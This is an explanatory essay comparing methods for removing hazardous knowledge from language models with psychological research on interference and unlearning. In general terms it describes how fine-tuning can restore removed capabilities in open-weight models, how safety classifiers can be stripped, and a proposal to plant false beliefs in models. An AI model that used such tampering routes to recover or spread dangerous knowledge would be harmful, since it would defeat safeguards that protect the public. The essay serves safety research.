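# Interference versus suppression in removing dangerous capabilities from AI models

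## What it means to remove a capability from a model

Capability removal means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has a particular piece of knowledge or skill. Teaching a model to refuse is different because it leaves the knowledge in place. Developers mainly want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Training a new model from scratch without the dangerous material would be the cleanest remedy, but it is too expensive to do routinely, so most methods alter the trained model. Some make the old answer less likely without replacing it, while others teach a different answer to the same question. Psychologists have studied this second kind of learning in people for more than a century, and they have long disagreed about what happens to the old memory.

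### Weights, loss and the two sets of text

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training loss measures the network's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss and applies it. Pretraining does this on a very large general corpus, and fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

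Removal methods usually need a forget set, which holds material the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds material on which it should still perform well. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a forget set for biology from research papers and one for cybersecurity from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To measure hazardous knowledge, they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) also uses hazard-related papers as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set.

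Choosing a retain set is difficult because text close to the forget set can reteach what the training is meant to remove. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but their method worked better with Wikitext, whose content is further from the forget set. Removal was less precise with Wikitext, however. The model kept its performance on college biology, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

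### Pushing an answer down, or training another

Gradient ascent is ordinary training run in reverse, so that the error on the forget set rises. Researchers usually add a retain term:

Loss = −Loss_forget + a × Loss_retain

The training procedure still minimises the whole expression. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the error on the forget set grows. The retain term keeps the error on everything else low, and the number a sets the balance between the two terms. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested this combination under the name gradient difference. When a is zero, it is plain gradient ascent.

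−Loss_forget has no lower bound, which is a problem because training can always reduce it further by making an already improbable answer even less probable. The loss on an answer is about 0.7 when its probability is one half, 4.6 at one in a hundred, and 13.8 at one in a million. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that in a simple classifier the gradient hardly shrinks once the model has stopped giving the answer, so the weights keep changing at a steady rate. They then tried plain gradient ascent on a Llama model that had learned biographies of invented authors. The model's general performance soon fell to zero, and it produced gibberish.

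Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces gradient ascent's forget term with (2/β) × log(1 + (p_new/p_old)^β), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of the unwanted answer now and in the original model, and β is a constant the researcher chooses. This expression cannot fall below zero, and the push against the unwanted answer fades as that answer becomes rarer. With β at 1, an answer that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability receives about a fiftieth of the initial push. NPO needs no replacement answer, so it is still suppression, and it becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

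Li and colleagues introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which scrambles a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, rather than targeting its answers directly. Training pushes one layer's activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, which later layers cannot easily use, and keeps its activations for retain-set text close to their original values. In Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) still lists RMU among the most widely used methods.

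Training a rival response uses gradient descent in its normal direction:

Loss = Loss_rival + a × Loss_retain

Here Loss_rival is the ordinary training loss on the same questions paired with different answers. If each question has only one rival answer, the lowest possible loss is zero, which the model reaches when it gives that answer with probability 1. Zhang and colleagues describe two options for the rival answer, a plausible but false one and "I don't know". Deeb and Roger turned every wrong option in a set of multiple-choice questions into a statement and trained the model on all of those statements.

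These options share a formula but teach the model different things. "I don't know" is the same reply to every question, and a model can learn to give it indiscriminately. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also said they didn't know the answers to commonsense questions. Training on specific false answers ties a new response to each old cue, which is much closer to what psychologists have studied.

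### The A-B, A-C experiment

Research on interference between habits began in the 1890s. In 1892 John Bergström had people sort packs of cards into piles and found that they slowed down when he moved the piles, because the first arrangement interfered with the second. Later research studied the reverse effect, called retroactive interference, in which new learning disturbs old. Psychologists have a standard experimental design for producing it.

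A participant first learns a list of pairs, A-B, such as pairs of words, until they reliably give the response B to the cue A. They then learn a second list, A-C, with the same cues and new responses. Finally, the experimenter presents A and tests whether the participant recalls B. Other participants do something unrelated instead of learning the second list, and their memory for B provides the baseline. In a classic version from 1954, Briggs had people learn twelve pairs perfectly before they started the second list. As they mastered the C responses, they gave fewer and fewer B responses, until they gave C more often than B.

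In a model, A is the question, B is the dangerous answer and C is the replacement. Pretraining corresponds to learning the first list, and fine-tuning on rival answers corresponds to learning the second. An evaluator then asks the question again to see whether the dangerous answer appears. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would correspond to the unrelated activity.

The comparison is rough in at least one respect. Briggs's participants had only twelve word pairs to lose, whereas a dangerous capability covers more questions than anyone could list. Li and colleagues wanted a method that removes a field of knowledge using a limited sample of it, so they kept their benchmark questions out of the training material. A rival answer that displaces the old one only for the exact questions in the fine-tuning set would count as interference in the laboratory but would be nearly useless as a safeguard.

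### Gone from storage, or only out of reach

Someone who has learned to say B when shown A, but now fails to, may have lost the association from storage. Or the association may be intact, but retrieval fails because a competing response, C, comes to mind first. A single recall test gives the same score in both cases. The difference shows only when conditions change, for instance when a hint or a little practice brings B back faster than anyone could have learned it for the first time.

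Deeb and Roger make the same distinction for models, between hidden and removed information, and define removal exactly. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that date. If a method truly removes the fact, the treated weights should not differ predictably between the real world and the imagined one. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the removal method, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It is also very strict, since even a faint trace of the answer in the weights counts as failure.

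Neither loss function above includes this quantity. Gradient ascent and training on rival answers both target the probability of an answer. RMU targets activations at one layer and changes the weights of only three layers, and Li and colleagues conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Researchers therefore look for surviving knowledge with relearning tests, in which they fine-tune a treated model on related material and measure how much of the knowledge returns.

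### Why public weights make the difference matter

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can tolerate some retrieval failure because it can screen requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model, and users cannot retrain it unless the company lets them. Hidden knowledge is still a weakness, since cleverly worded prompts sometimes reach it.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of those defences. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, notes that users can often remove safety classifiers and cheaply undo post-training protections by fine-tuning. In the paper it summarises, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call the robust protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem. They cite work in which a few hundred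 steps of fine-tuning restored a lost capability at negligible cost. Developers also cannot recall downloaded copies to correct a mistake, so everyone with a copy keeps any dangerous knowledge that remains in the weights.

Developers of open models have mostly responded by keeping dangerous material out of training or by measuring how dangerous a model could be made before releasing it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly three trillion parameters whose weights it planned to publish by early November. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and its reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. OpenAI had measured the worst case for its gpt-oss model in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of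 open weight LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of the company's closed model o3.

The American company Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar worst-case study on its open-weight model Inkling, and four outside organisations also ran tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats how to reduce dangerous knowledge, whether through data curation or later training, as an open research question. Filtering the training data resists tampering better than removing knowledge after training, but it adds little to the cost of tampering. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins, then recovered the lost performance, even in the largest model, with about $80 of computing time.

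### Two traps in the vocabulary

"Unlearning" means different things in psychology and machine learning. In psychology, associative unlearning is the hypothesis that learning a new association (A-C) causes forgetting by weakening the old association (A-B) itself. In machine learning, unlearning covers any method for removing chosen data, knowledge or abilities, regardless of what happens inside the network. Successful unlearning in the machine learning sense is therefore not evidence for the psychological hypothesis.

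*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals in machine unlearning. "Untraining" aims to cancel the effect of particular examples, called the forget set, and produce the model that would have resulted from training on everything else. "Unlearning" aims for a model that never saw any example of the concept, including examples left out of the forget set. If a forget set contains three papers on a pathogen and thirty others in the training data repeat their contents, perfect untraining may change almost nothing, because the remaining thirty teach the same facts. Removing dangerous knowledge is therefore an unlearning problem.

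Methods that work on specific sentences can miss that target. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the unwanted text but still produced paraphrases of it, because the probability taken from one wording had moved to others with the same meaning. They also acknowledge that their definition of unlearning suits only concepts that correspond to an identifiable part of the training data. Hacking skill may fit this definition poorly, since it draws heavily on ordinary programming. Their distinction concerns how much material a method should reach, and they set aside whether the method deletes knowledge or suppresses it.

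Gradient ascent teaches no new answer (C) to compete with the old one (B), so it is also a mistake to treat it as the machine version of forgetting through interference. Its nearest relative in memory research is extinction, in which an animal repeatedly meets a trained signal without the outcome that used to follow. The likeness is loose, because extinction only withholds the outcome, while gradient ascent actively penalises the old answer. Findings about the A-B, A-C design apply directly to rival responses, but they provide little evidence about gradient ascent unless someone compares the two.

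Researchers could draw three main conclusions about models from this. The first is that a rival response weakens the old association itself, so training on replacement answers should remove more than gradient ascent does. The second is that the rival response only outcompetes the old answer at retrieval, so the old answer remains stored and can return. The third and most sceptical is that neither kind of training removes a capability permanently, and that lasting removal requires a fresh set of weights or training data that never contained the knowledge.

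## The case that a rival response weakens the old one

The leading account of retroactive interference in the 1930s came from the American psychologist John McGeoch. He argued that an old association, A-B, keeps its full strength while people learn a new one, A-C, and that B and C compete when A appears. Psychologists later called this the independence hypothesis. Anyone who thinks a rival answer removes a capability, rather than only competing with it, has to show that the hypothesis is wrong.

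### A loss that competition could not explain

If people fail to recall B because C is a stronger competing response, they should often say C when asked for B. Psychologists call these errors intrusions, and they should become more common as practice strengthens the second list. In 1940 Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin tested this with lists that people learned in serial order, varying the number of practice trials on the second list. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) reports that loss of the first list grew with practice and then levelled off, dipping slightly at 40 trials, while intrusions rose at first and then fell steeply. *Retroactive Inhibition in Free Recall as a Function of List Organization* (Perlmutter, 1971) reports that intrusions peaked after 10 trials but the loss kept growing until 20.

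Melton and Irwin subtracted the loss that came with intrusions from the total loss. The remainder, which they called Factor X, was much larger than the part they subtracted. They tentatively suggested that it was unlearning, a weakening of the first-list responses during practice on the second list. On this account, learners still produce the old responses during that practice, aloud or silently, but the responses are now wrong and go unrewarded, so they weaken, much as an animal's trained response does in extinction.

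If two equally practiced lists only compete at recall, they should interfere with each other equally, but if learning the second list also weakens the first, interference should reduce recall of the first list more. In 1941, Melton and von Lackum gave people the same number of trials on both lists, then tested half of them on the first list and half on the second twenty minutes later. Interference had reduced recall of the first list more. MacLeod notes in *Interference theory*, a handbook chapter on the history of the field, that a later experiment with word pairs found the same pattern in a weaker form.

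Intrusions may also fall for another reason. Someone who knows the second list very well can tell that C belongs to it, and so may think of C, reject it and stay silent. Competition would then still cause the loss, but without visible intrusions. Thune and Underwood gave this idea some support in 1943, when they found that Factor X fell between two and ten trials on the second list and then rose sharply at twenty. Unlearning should not reverse with more practice. Underwood later tested the silent-rejection idea directly by giving people eight seconds to respond instead of two. If they had been using the two seconds to reject C, the extra time should have let them reach B as well. It did not reduce the loss, which counted in favour of unlearning.

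### Asking for both responses

Briggs's 1954 experiment had the same weakness as the earlier ones. He asked for the first response that came to mind, so a person who said C might still have known B. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood let people give both responses.

Barnes and Underwood's participants learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable with an unrelated adjective, until they got through the list once without a mistake. They then began a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. The researchers stopped different groups after 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials on this list, gave them the eight syllables, and allowed four minutes to write down both adjectives for each. This procedure is called modified modified free recall (MMFR) because it modifies Briggs's modification of free recall.

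Each feature of the test addresses one way competition could keep a person from producing B. People can write both answers, so giving C first doesn't lose them the mark for B. They have four minutes for eight syllables, which leaves time to recall B even if C comes to mind first. They also don't need to remember which list B came from, because answers from both lists count. If B is still missing, the natural conclusion is that the person no longer has it available.

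As practice on the second list increased, people could write steadily fewer adjectives from the first list, while their recall of the second list rose. The time spent on that practice could not account for the drop in first-list recall. Perlmutter reports that Postman and Keppel found the same pattern in 1967 with single words instead of pairs. Recall of the original words dropped progressively after one, four and six trials on a new list.

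According to Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, most memory researchers came to regard the 1959 experiment as proof of unlearning, although later findings raised doubts about whether MMFR excludes competition. Barnes and Underwood, whose experiment is the best-known evidence for this view, were more cautious than many who cited them. MacLeod notes that they thought the loss was more like extinction, in which the tendency to respond declines but the response is not forgotten, than an actual loss from memory.

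### Whether the link itself weakens

A person can fail an MMFR test because they can no longer recall the adjective at all, or because they can still produce it but no longer know which syllable it went with. Only the second failure is a weakening of the A-B association.

Barnes distinguished damage to the links between cues and responses from difficulty producing the responses in her doctoral research, which she published in 1964 under the name McGovern. She gave some participants all the syllables and adjectives from the first list and asked them to match each syllable with its adjective. Participants don't have to recall the adjectives in this test, so errors must come from the links. She predicted that a second list with the same cues would damage specific links, whereas a second list with new cues and new responses would only make the old responses harder to produce. Delprato reports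 that her results fitted these predictions, apart from a few inconsistencies. In 1968 Garskof found that matching grew progressively worse with more practice on the second list, which extended the Barnes and Underwood result from the responses to the links. This is stronger evidence than MMFR alone that rival responses weaken old associations.

The type of rival response also matters. Postman, Keppel and Stark reasoned in 1965 that an old response can be unlearned only if it comes to mind during the new learning, and that this would happen less often if the new responses were of a different type. People who had learned a list of adjectives lost significantly fewer of those responses after learning a list of letters than after learning a second list of adjectives.

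### Retrieval-induced forgetting

The research so far concerns new responses that people learn after the old ones. Retrieval-induced forgetting can happen between things a person already knows, when practice at recalling one makes a related one harder to recall.

In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork introduced a design with three phases. People first studied words paired with categories, such as fruit-orange and fruit-banana. They then practised retrieving half of the words from half of the categories, with the category and the first two letters as a prompt. After a delay they tried to recall all the words. They remembered about 74% of the practised words, 49% of the words from unpractised categories, and 38% of the unpractised words in practised categories, such as banana when they had practised orange. Practising some words in a category had therefore reduced recall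 of the others by about eleven percentage points.

Competition could also explain this, because "fruit" now brings orange to mind first. Anderson and Barbara Spellman therefore tested words in 1995 with a cue that participants had not practised. Participants who had practised red-blood became worse at recalling strawberry, which is also red, even though they had studied it under "food" and were tested with that cue. Blood was not linked to "food", so it could not compete with strawberry for that cue. Anderson and Spellman concluded that retrieving blood had inhibited strawberry itself, making it harder to recall with any cue.

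The claim is still disputed. Gino Camp, Diane Pecher and Henk Schmidt found no forgetting in 2007 when they used new cues specific to each word. Critics also suspect that people given a new cue silently use the original category as well, in which case competition could still explain the forgetting. A 2014 meta-analysis by Kou Murayama and colleagues mostly favoured inhibition, but the results varied with the type of test.

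The fresh-cue result would be important for capability removal if it also held for AI models. If training a model to give one answer weakened the competing knowledge itself, the effect should extend to questions outside the fine-tuning set. But people still recalled more than a third of the affected words, and a safeguard would need a far larger effect.

### What the argument predicts for models

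The argument for language models is that the old answer and the rival are responses to the same question, so training on the rival has to change what the network does with that question. Gradient ascent changes it too, but without giving the model a specific answer to learn instead. If models behave like Barnes and Underwood's participants, the old association should weaken as the model learns the new one, and a relearning test should recover less of it than after suppression.

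The human experiments also suggest that a wrong date should displace the correct date better than "I don't know" does, for the same reason that adjectives displaced adjectives better than letters did. They suggest continuing training after the old answer stops appearing, since Melton and Irwin's participants kept losing the first list after intrusions had peaked. They also support including multiple-choice questions in evaluations. These supply the correct answer, as McGovern's matching test did, and so can reveal a link that survives after the model stops producing the answer on its own.

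The parallel is weak at a central point because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include the step that psychologists describe, in which the old response comes to mind, proves wrong and weakens because it isn't rewarded. The training procedure supplies the rival answer and makes it more probable, whether or not the model would have given the old one. This makes the old answer less probable, but could do so without any lasting change to the association behind it.

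### A removal method built on interference

*Forgetting is Competition* (Ranjan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explicitly bases a removal method, SurgUn, on the psychological theory. SurgUn works on diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise. During training, such a model receives a noisy picture and a text prompt and predicts the noise.

To remove "bird", SurgUn keeps the prompt for a bird but trains the model towards pictures of other things, such as candles, cheese and buildings. It draws these rivals from a fixed set of 100 concepts in five categories. In simplified form, the loss is:

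Loss = log(error on rival pictures) − log(error on target pictures)

Both errors measure the gap between the noise in the picture and the noise the model predicts when given the bird prompt. The first term falls as the prompt fits the rivals better, and the second falls as it fits birds worse. The second term is a gentler form of gradient ascent, because the logarithm weakens the push away from birds as the error grows. SurgUn therefore combines a rival response with suppression.

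The method changes only one attention block, a part of the network that relates the picture to the prompt. Ranjan and colleagues chose the block by training each candidate separately and looking at the resulting pictures. A removal run used five pictures of the target and 1,000 training steps, and took about 25 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers then picked the saved version that best balanced forgetting the target with keeping everything else.

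SurgUn was tested on three image models, using a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. After it removed an object from Stable Diffusion v1.5, 95.4% of the pictures made from prompts for that object no longer registered as the target. Accuracy was 93.2% on other objects and 95.2% on styles. An older method called ESD removed objects almost as often, at 92.2%, but its accuracy on other objects fell to 55.8%. When the target was a style, a rival method named SAeUron removed slightly less than SurgUn but preserved more.

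The removal also held up when the wording changed. After SurgUn removed "cat" from Stable Diffusion v1.5, prompts for a kitten or a tabby produced no recognisable pictures of either, although 15% of the pictures for "British shorthair" were still recognisable. Ranjan and colleagues also tested prompts designed to bring back violent imagery. The longest of these succeeded 10% of the time against SurgUn and 98% of the time against concept ablation, a method that redirects each target to a nearby category. Their explanation is that a single substitute leaves a route back to the old concept, while SurgUn scatters the output over about 30 classes and leaves no stable route.

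That explanation may be right, but the experiments do not isolate the rivals' contribution to forgetting. With only a quarter of the rival concepts, SurgUn still removed the target 95% of the time, against 100% with the full set. The full set raised accuracy on the other domain much more, from 59% to 87%, so the additional rivals mainly protected the rest of the model. Ranjan and colleagues also tested the push away from the target by itself. It did worse, but on a score that averages forgetting and retention together. They did not test the rival term alone, which is the comparison needed to resolve the dispute over interference.

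Ranjan and colleagues also did not test relearning. Their four robustness tests check whether related concepts survive, whether the method can remove several concepts in turn, whether it covers paraphrases and close variants, and whether it resists adversarial prompts. None involves fine-tuning the treated model on pictures of the removed concept. There is some reason to expect the concept would come back. Training almost any one block could stop the model drawing the target, which they take as confirmation that the network spreads each concept over many places. A change to one block presumably leaves most of those places as they were. In summarizing retroactive interference, they describe the old association as weaker "even though it is not erased".

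### Teaching a model false facts

Fabien Roger, who wrote the strict definition of removal with Aghyad Deeb, has proposed a different use for rival answers. A developer would rewrite documents on a dangerous topic to contain false information, then fine-tune the model on them. If the developer does this well, the model cannot distinguish the true information it has learned about the topic from the false. Roger considers this almost as disabling as having no information about the topic. He also suggests mixing the false documents into pretraining, though he regards that as closer to filtering, because the true information was never there to remove.

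This plan can work even if the old association keeps its full strength, as long as nothing in the weights marks the true answer as true. The amount of information it removes depends on the number of equally believable answers. If a date could fall in any of 100 years, a model that knows the year has log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information about it. If one false year seems just as likely, the model can't tell which of the two is right, but it can still rule out the other 98 and keeps about 5.6 bits. With k equally believable years, including the true one, log₂(100/k) bits remain. A single false answer therefore removes very little by Deeb and Roger's definition.

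The effect is larger for someone trying to complete a long task. If the task depends on ten separate facts and the model gives two equally likely versions of each, the chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. The protection is much weaker if the person can check the facts one at a time.

Making the false version believable is the hard part, because pretraining connects a true fact to many others, and a false one that contradicts them will stand out. Roger says the approach needs care, and the simplest version, which he and Deeb tested, did not work. He also thinks it could extend from facts to most skills, because skills depend on facts. For example, a model that has lost Python's syntax cannot write Python. One objection is that networks may store memorised facts and learned skills in different kinds of circuit, so success with facts might not carry over to skills.

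### The price of planting falsehoods

Roger himself raised several practical objections. The most obvious is that users may believe the false answers. A student or doctor who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a confident false answer has no warning that it is wrong. A developer could limit the damage by planting falsehoods only in narrow areas with few legitimate users, announcing those areas, and giving vetted researchers an untreated model. It could also train the model to refuse questions in those areas, so that only someone who got round the refusal would see the false answers. But the falsehoods could still spread further. If they reached introductory virology, as RMU's effects did, the model would misinform people about ordinary medicine.

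Another objection is that people could find the falsehoods and filter them out, either by compiling a public list or by asking the model the same question many times and checking its answers against an outside source. A source good enough to settle the question would often have supplied the answer anyway, but checking a short list of candidates can be much easier than finding the answer from nothing. A developer could lengthen the list by planting several false answers to each question, but the true answer would still be on it. Repeated sampling fails only if training has weakened the old association so far that the true answer no longer turns up more often than chance. False facts therefore protect against repeated sampling only if they cause the kind of unlearning that Barnes and Underwood's experiment seemed to demonstrate.

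Roger's last concern is that a company that deliberately gives a model false beliefs would find it harder to make the model believe its promises. Some researchers hope to make credible promises to AI systems, for example to pay them for their work. The company could tell the model that some of its beliefs about a certain subject are false without saying which. This would not undo the protection, because the model still could not tell which beliefs were false. But the model would have to trust the company's word that its false beliefs were limited to that subject.

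## The case that a rival response only hides the old one

The idea that a new response leaves the old one intact dates from the start of interference research, when Bergström drew it from his card-sorting experiments in 1894. After he moved the piles, people often put cards where the old piles had been. People who got a second pack with different words or pictures barely slowed down, so tiredness could not explain the effect. According to MacLeod, Bergström concluded that he was seeing "still persisting associations" and not "the results of their effacement".

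His evidence showed that an old habit still exists when a person starts learning a new one, because it disrupts the new one, but the old habit could have weakened by the end. McGeoch went further in 1932 with the independence hypothesis, which holds that the old response loses no strength. He attributed forgetting to competition and to changes in surroundings. The surroundings in which people learn something serve as a cue, so people recall less when tested in different ones. On this view, a person can be unable to recall a response for years even though it is still fully stored.

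### Responses that came back

In 1948 Underwood had people learn an A-B list and an A-C list in quick succession. They recalled the second list better after five hours, but both equally well after two days, because they had forgotten part of the second list and none of the first. Underwood proposed that unlearning was a form of extinction. Extinguished responses in animals can return with time, so unlearned words might too.

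Briggs's 1954 experiment seemed to confirm this spontaneous recovery. After people had learned both lists, he waited different lengths of time and asked for the first response that came to mind. The longer he waited, the more often they gave B, although they had not practised it again. His test could not show whether B had grown stronger or C had grown weaker, since either change would make B come to mind first more often.

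Recovery also helped explain proactive interference, in which an earlier list disrupts memory for a later one. People recall the A-C list almost normally just after learning it, but the harm from the A-B list grows over the following hours. If the B responses are recovering during that time, they should compete more and more with the C responses. Mensink and Raaijmakers describe interference theory at the end of the 1950s as in excellent shape.

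This success depended on a much weaker idea of unlearning. If an association can return without new training, the earlier loss did not erase it. For someone who wants to remove a dangerous capability, unlearning in this sense would be little better than competition.

### The test that was supposed to exclude competition

The case for unlearning relied heavily on Barnes and Underwood's MMFR test. In 1963 Koppenaal used the test to measure both lists after various delays, and his results undermined the theory.

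He found proactive interference, which MMFR should have prevented. His participants learned the A-C list last, so no later list could have caused them to unlearn it. They could also write B and C side by side, so B should not have kept them from giving C. Yet they recalled fewer C responses than people who had learned only one list. Three other researchers found the same thing over the next four years. The most obvious explanation is that competition affects MMFR after all. If so, the loss that Barnes and Underwood measured may not have been unlearning.

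Koppenaal also concluded that MMFR showed no sign of spontaneous recovery. This counted against Underwood's comparison with extinction, but it was also a problem for McGeoch's side, because if B is intact and only hidden, it should become easier to recall as the competition fades.

Recognition tests gave the independence hypothesis stronger support. In a typical version, people see a cue with four responses from the first list and choose the one it was paired with. Postman and Stark reported in 1969 that people who had learned an A-C list did this about as well as people whose second list was unrelated. They did clearly worse only when the second list rearranged the old cues and responses into new pairs. If learning C had badly damaged the link between A and B, people should have struggled to recognise the pair.

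This is hard to reconcile with the matching experiments of McGovern and Garskof, in which people made more errors after an A-C list even though they could see all the responses. Mensink and Raaijmakers also point out that recognition tends to be slightly worse after an A-C list, though usually not by a statistically significant amount. Recognition tests therefore suggest that most of the old association survives, but they don't rule out some weakening.

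Another argument was that if learning C weakens B, people should be less likely to remember B for the cues whose C they remember. James Greeno and colleagues argued in 1978 that most experiments showed no such relation. Postman and Underwood had already objected that independent recall of B and C does not rule out unlearning. The correlation between the two is also a crude test of unlearning. When Mensink and Raaijmakers simulated recall with no unlearning, they got correlations from −0.14 to 0.05, depending on how much the simulated people and word pairs differed.

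### Holding back a whole list

In 1968 Leo Postman, Karen Stark and Janet Fraser replaced unlearning with a mechanism called response-set suppression. They proposed that people learning to answer C stop giving answers from the first list by suppressing all the B responses as a set. The suppression continues for a while after the learning ends, making the whole first list hard to recall, and then wears off. The individual links between cues and responses stay intact, so people can still recognise the pairs.

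Postman, Stark and Fraser found a clear case of recovery in their own data. People learned three lists with the same cues (A-B, A-C and A-D) and took an MMFR test either 2 or 20 minutes later. After the longer delay they recalled fewer responses from the third list, about as many from the second, and more from the first. Since people could give all three responses, this was better evidence than Briggs's that the B responses themselves had become easier to recall. But when Postman, Stark and Fraser reviewed other experiments, they found recovery only in particular circumstances.

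Suppression had problems too. According to MacLeod, nobody specified how it worked. John Anderson and Gordon Bower argued in 1972 that people could tell the lists apart by the context in which they had learned each one, with no need for suppression. Suppression of the first list also could not explain why people forgot the second list on MMFR tests. Postman and Underwood had to add another process, in which recalling some words interferes with recalling others, and were not satisfied with the result. In 1973 they still saw no reason to abandon associative unlearning abruptly.

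### Forgetting with nothing weakened

Mensink and Raaijmakers showed in 1988 that a model without unlearning could reproduce most of the findings that had led psychologists to propose unlearning. They built the model on an existing theory called SAM (search of associative memory) and described it as a mathematical version of McGeoch's ideas.

In the model, every pair a person studies leaves its own record in memory, which the theory calls an image. Two strengths determine how easily the person can find it:

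- Item strength is the strength of the link from the cue to the image. It grows in proportion to study time and does not fade.
- Context strength depends on how closely the present context matches the context stored in the image.

The model treats context as a large pool of elements, only some of which are active at any moment. Studying a pair stores some of the active elements in its image. Over time, active elements drop out and inactive ones replace them. Just after the second list, the active elements are mostly ones stored with A-C, which gives C an advantage over B. That advantage shrinks as the context drifts. Earlier experiments support this role for context. In 1951 Ina Bilodeau and Harold Schlosberg found that people recalled the first list better if they had learned the second in a different room.

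When the cue A appears, the person searches memory in a limited number of attempts. Each attempt samples one image, and the chance of sampling A-B is

P = k₁btS₁ / [k₁btS₁ + k₂btS₂ + (n − 1)d(S₁ + S₂) + Z]

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of study trials on the two lists, t is the time per trial in seconds, and b is the item strength gained per second. S₁ and S₂ are the context strengths of the lists, and n is the number of pairs in each list. The small number d is the strength of the link from A to each unrelated pair, and Z is the interference from memories formed outside the experiment.

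Finding the image is not enough, because the person must also reconstruct the word from it. The chance of this depends only on the image's own strengths. With m attempts, the chance of recalling B is therefore

[1 − (1 − P)^m] × [1 − exp(−k₁bt − S₁)]

The first bracket is the chance of sampling the image at least once, and the second is the chance of recovering the word. Practice on the rival list, k₂, appears only in the denominator of P, so it makes the old image harder to find but leaves its strength unchanged.

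This example has two lists of eight pairs, with ten two-second trials on the first list. Mensink and Raaijmakers set b at 0.05, d at 0.01, Z at 0.001 and the number of attempts at four. The values used here for S₁ (0.2) and S₂ (0.25) are illustrative. If there is no second list, all the terms for it drop out.

| Trials on the rival list | Chance of sampling A-B per attempt | Chance of sampling it within four attempts | Chance of recovering the word | Chance of recalling B |
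|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second list | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Recall of B falls steadily with practice on C, much as it did for Barnes and Underwood's participants, although nothing stored about B has changed. The loss is easy to reverse. After 20 rival trials, allowing twenty attempts instead of four restores recall to 0.70. Spontaneous recovery also occurs if the context drifts so that S₂ halves while S₁ stays the same, and recall then rises from 0.50 to 0.62 with no new training.

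The model can also explain why recovery was so hard to find. Drift makes it easier to sample the old image instead of its rival, but it can also weaken the match between the present context and both images. When Mensink and Raaijmakers raised Z from 0.001 to 0.01, ordinary forgetting outpaced recovery and recall of B no longer rose. At other settings, recall of B dipped before it rose, so an experimenter who tested at the wrong two times would miss the recovery. The model is harder to refute because it is compatible with both Koppenaal's result and the opposite one.

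The model also attributes Factor X, the loss that Melton and Irwin could not explain by intrusions, to people recalling C, the second-list response, and silently rejecting it. In one simulation, the chance of correctly identifying a second-list response rose from 0.46 after two trials to 0.87 after twenty, so intrusions eventually fell while competition kept growing. Mensink and Raaijmakers acknowledged that intrusions rise and then fall only for some parameter values.

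The model's explanation of MMFR depends on how soon people give up. Barnes and Underwood gave people ample time, but the model still stops the search after four failed attempts. If people used the time to keep trying, the model would predict almost no loss. The model also assumes that learning C cannot alter the image of A-B. Its success therefore shows that psychologists did not need unlearning to explain their data, but not that unlearning never happens. Mensink and Raaijmakers aimed only to match the general pattern of each experiment's results.

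### Signs of a loss from storage

Bäuml (1996), in *A Markov model for measuring storage loss and retrieval failure*, tried to measure the two kinds of forgetting separately. He gave students lists of 25 words, each made up of ten related pairs, such as apple and pear, and five single words. Each student learned between one and five lists and then tried to recall all of them. Bäuml analysed their recall of the first list.

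Bäuml used the way people forget word pairs to estimate the chance that each additional list would make a pair unreachable or break it apart. People who have stored apple and pear as a unit should recall neither word if they can't reach the unit, but they may recall one without the other if it has broken up.

When every list used different categories, he found only retrieval failure, with each new list making about 12% of the remaining pairs unreachable. With rhyming pairs, retrieval failure rose to 24%, and the estimate for break-up was not reliably above zero. When all the lists drew their pairs from the same ten categories, each new list broke up about 27% of the pairs and made none unreachable. The share of pairs from which students recalled just one word rose from 5% with no later list to 27% with four.

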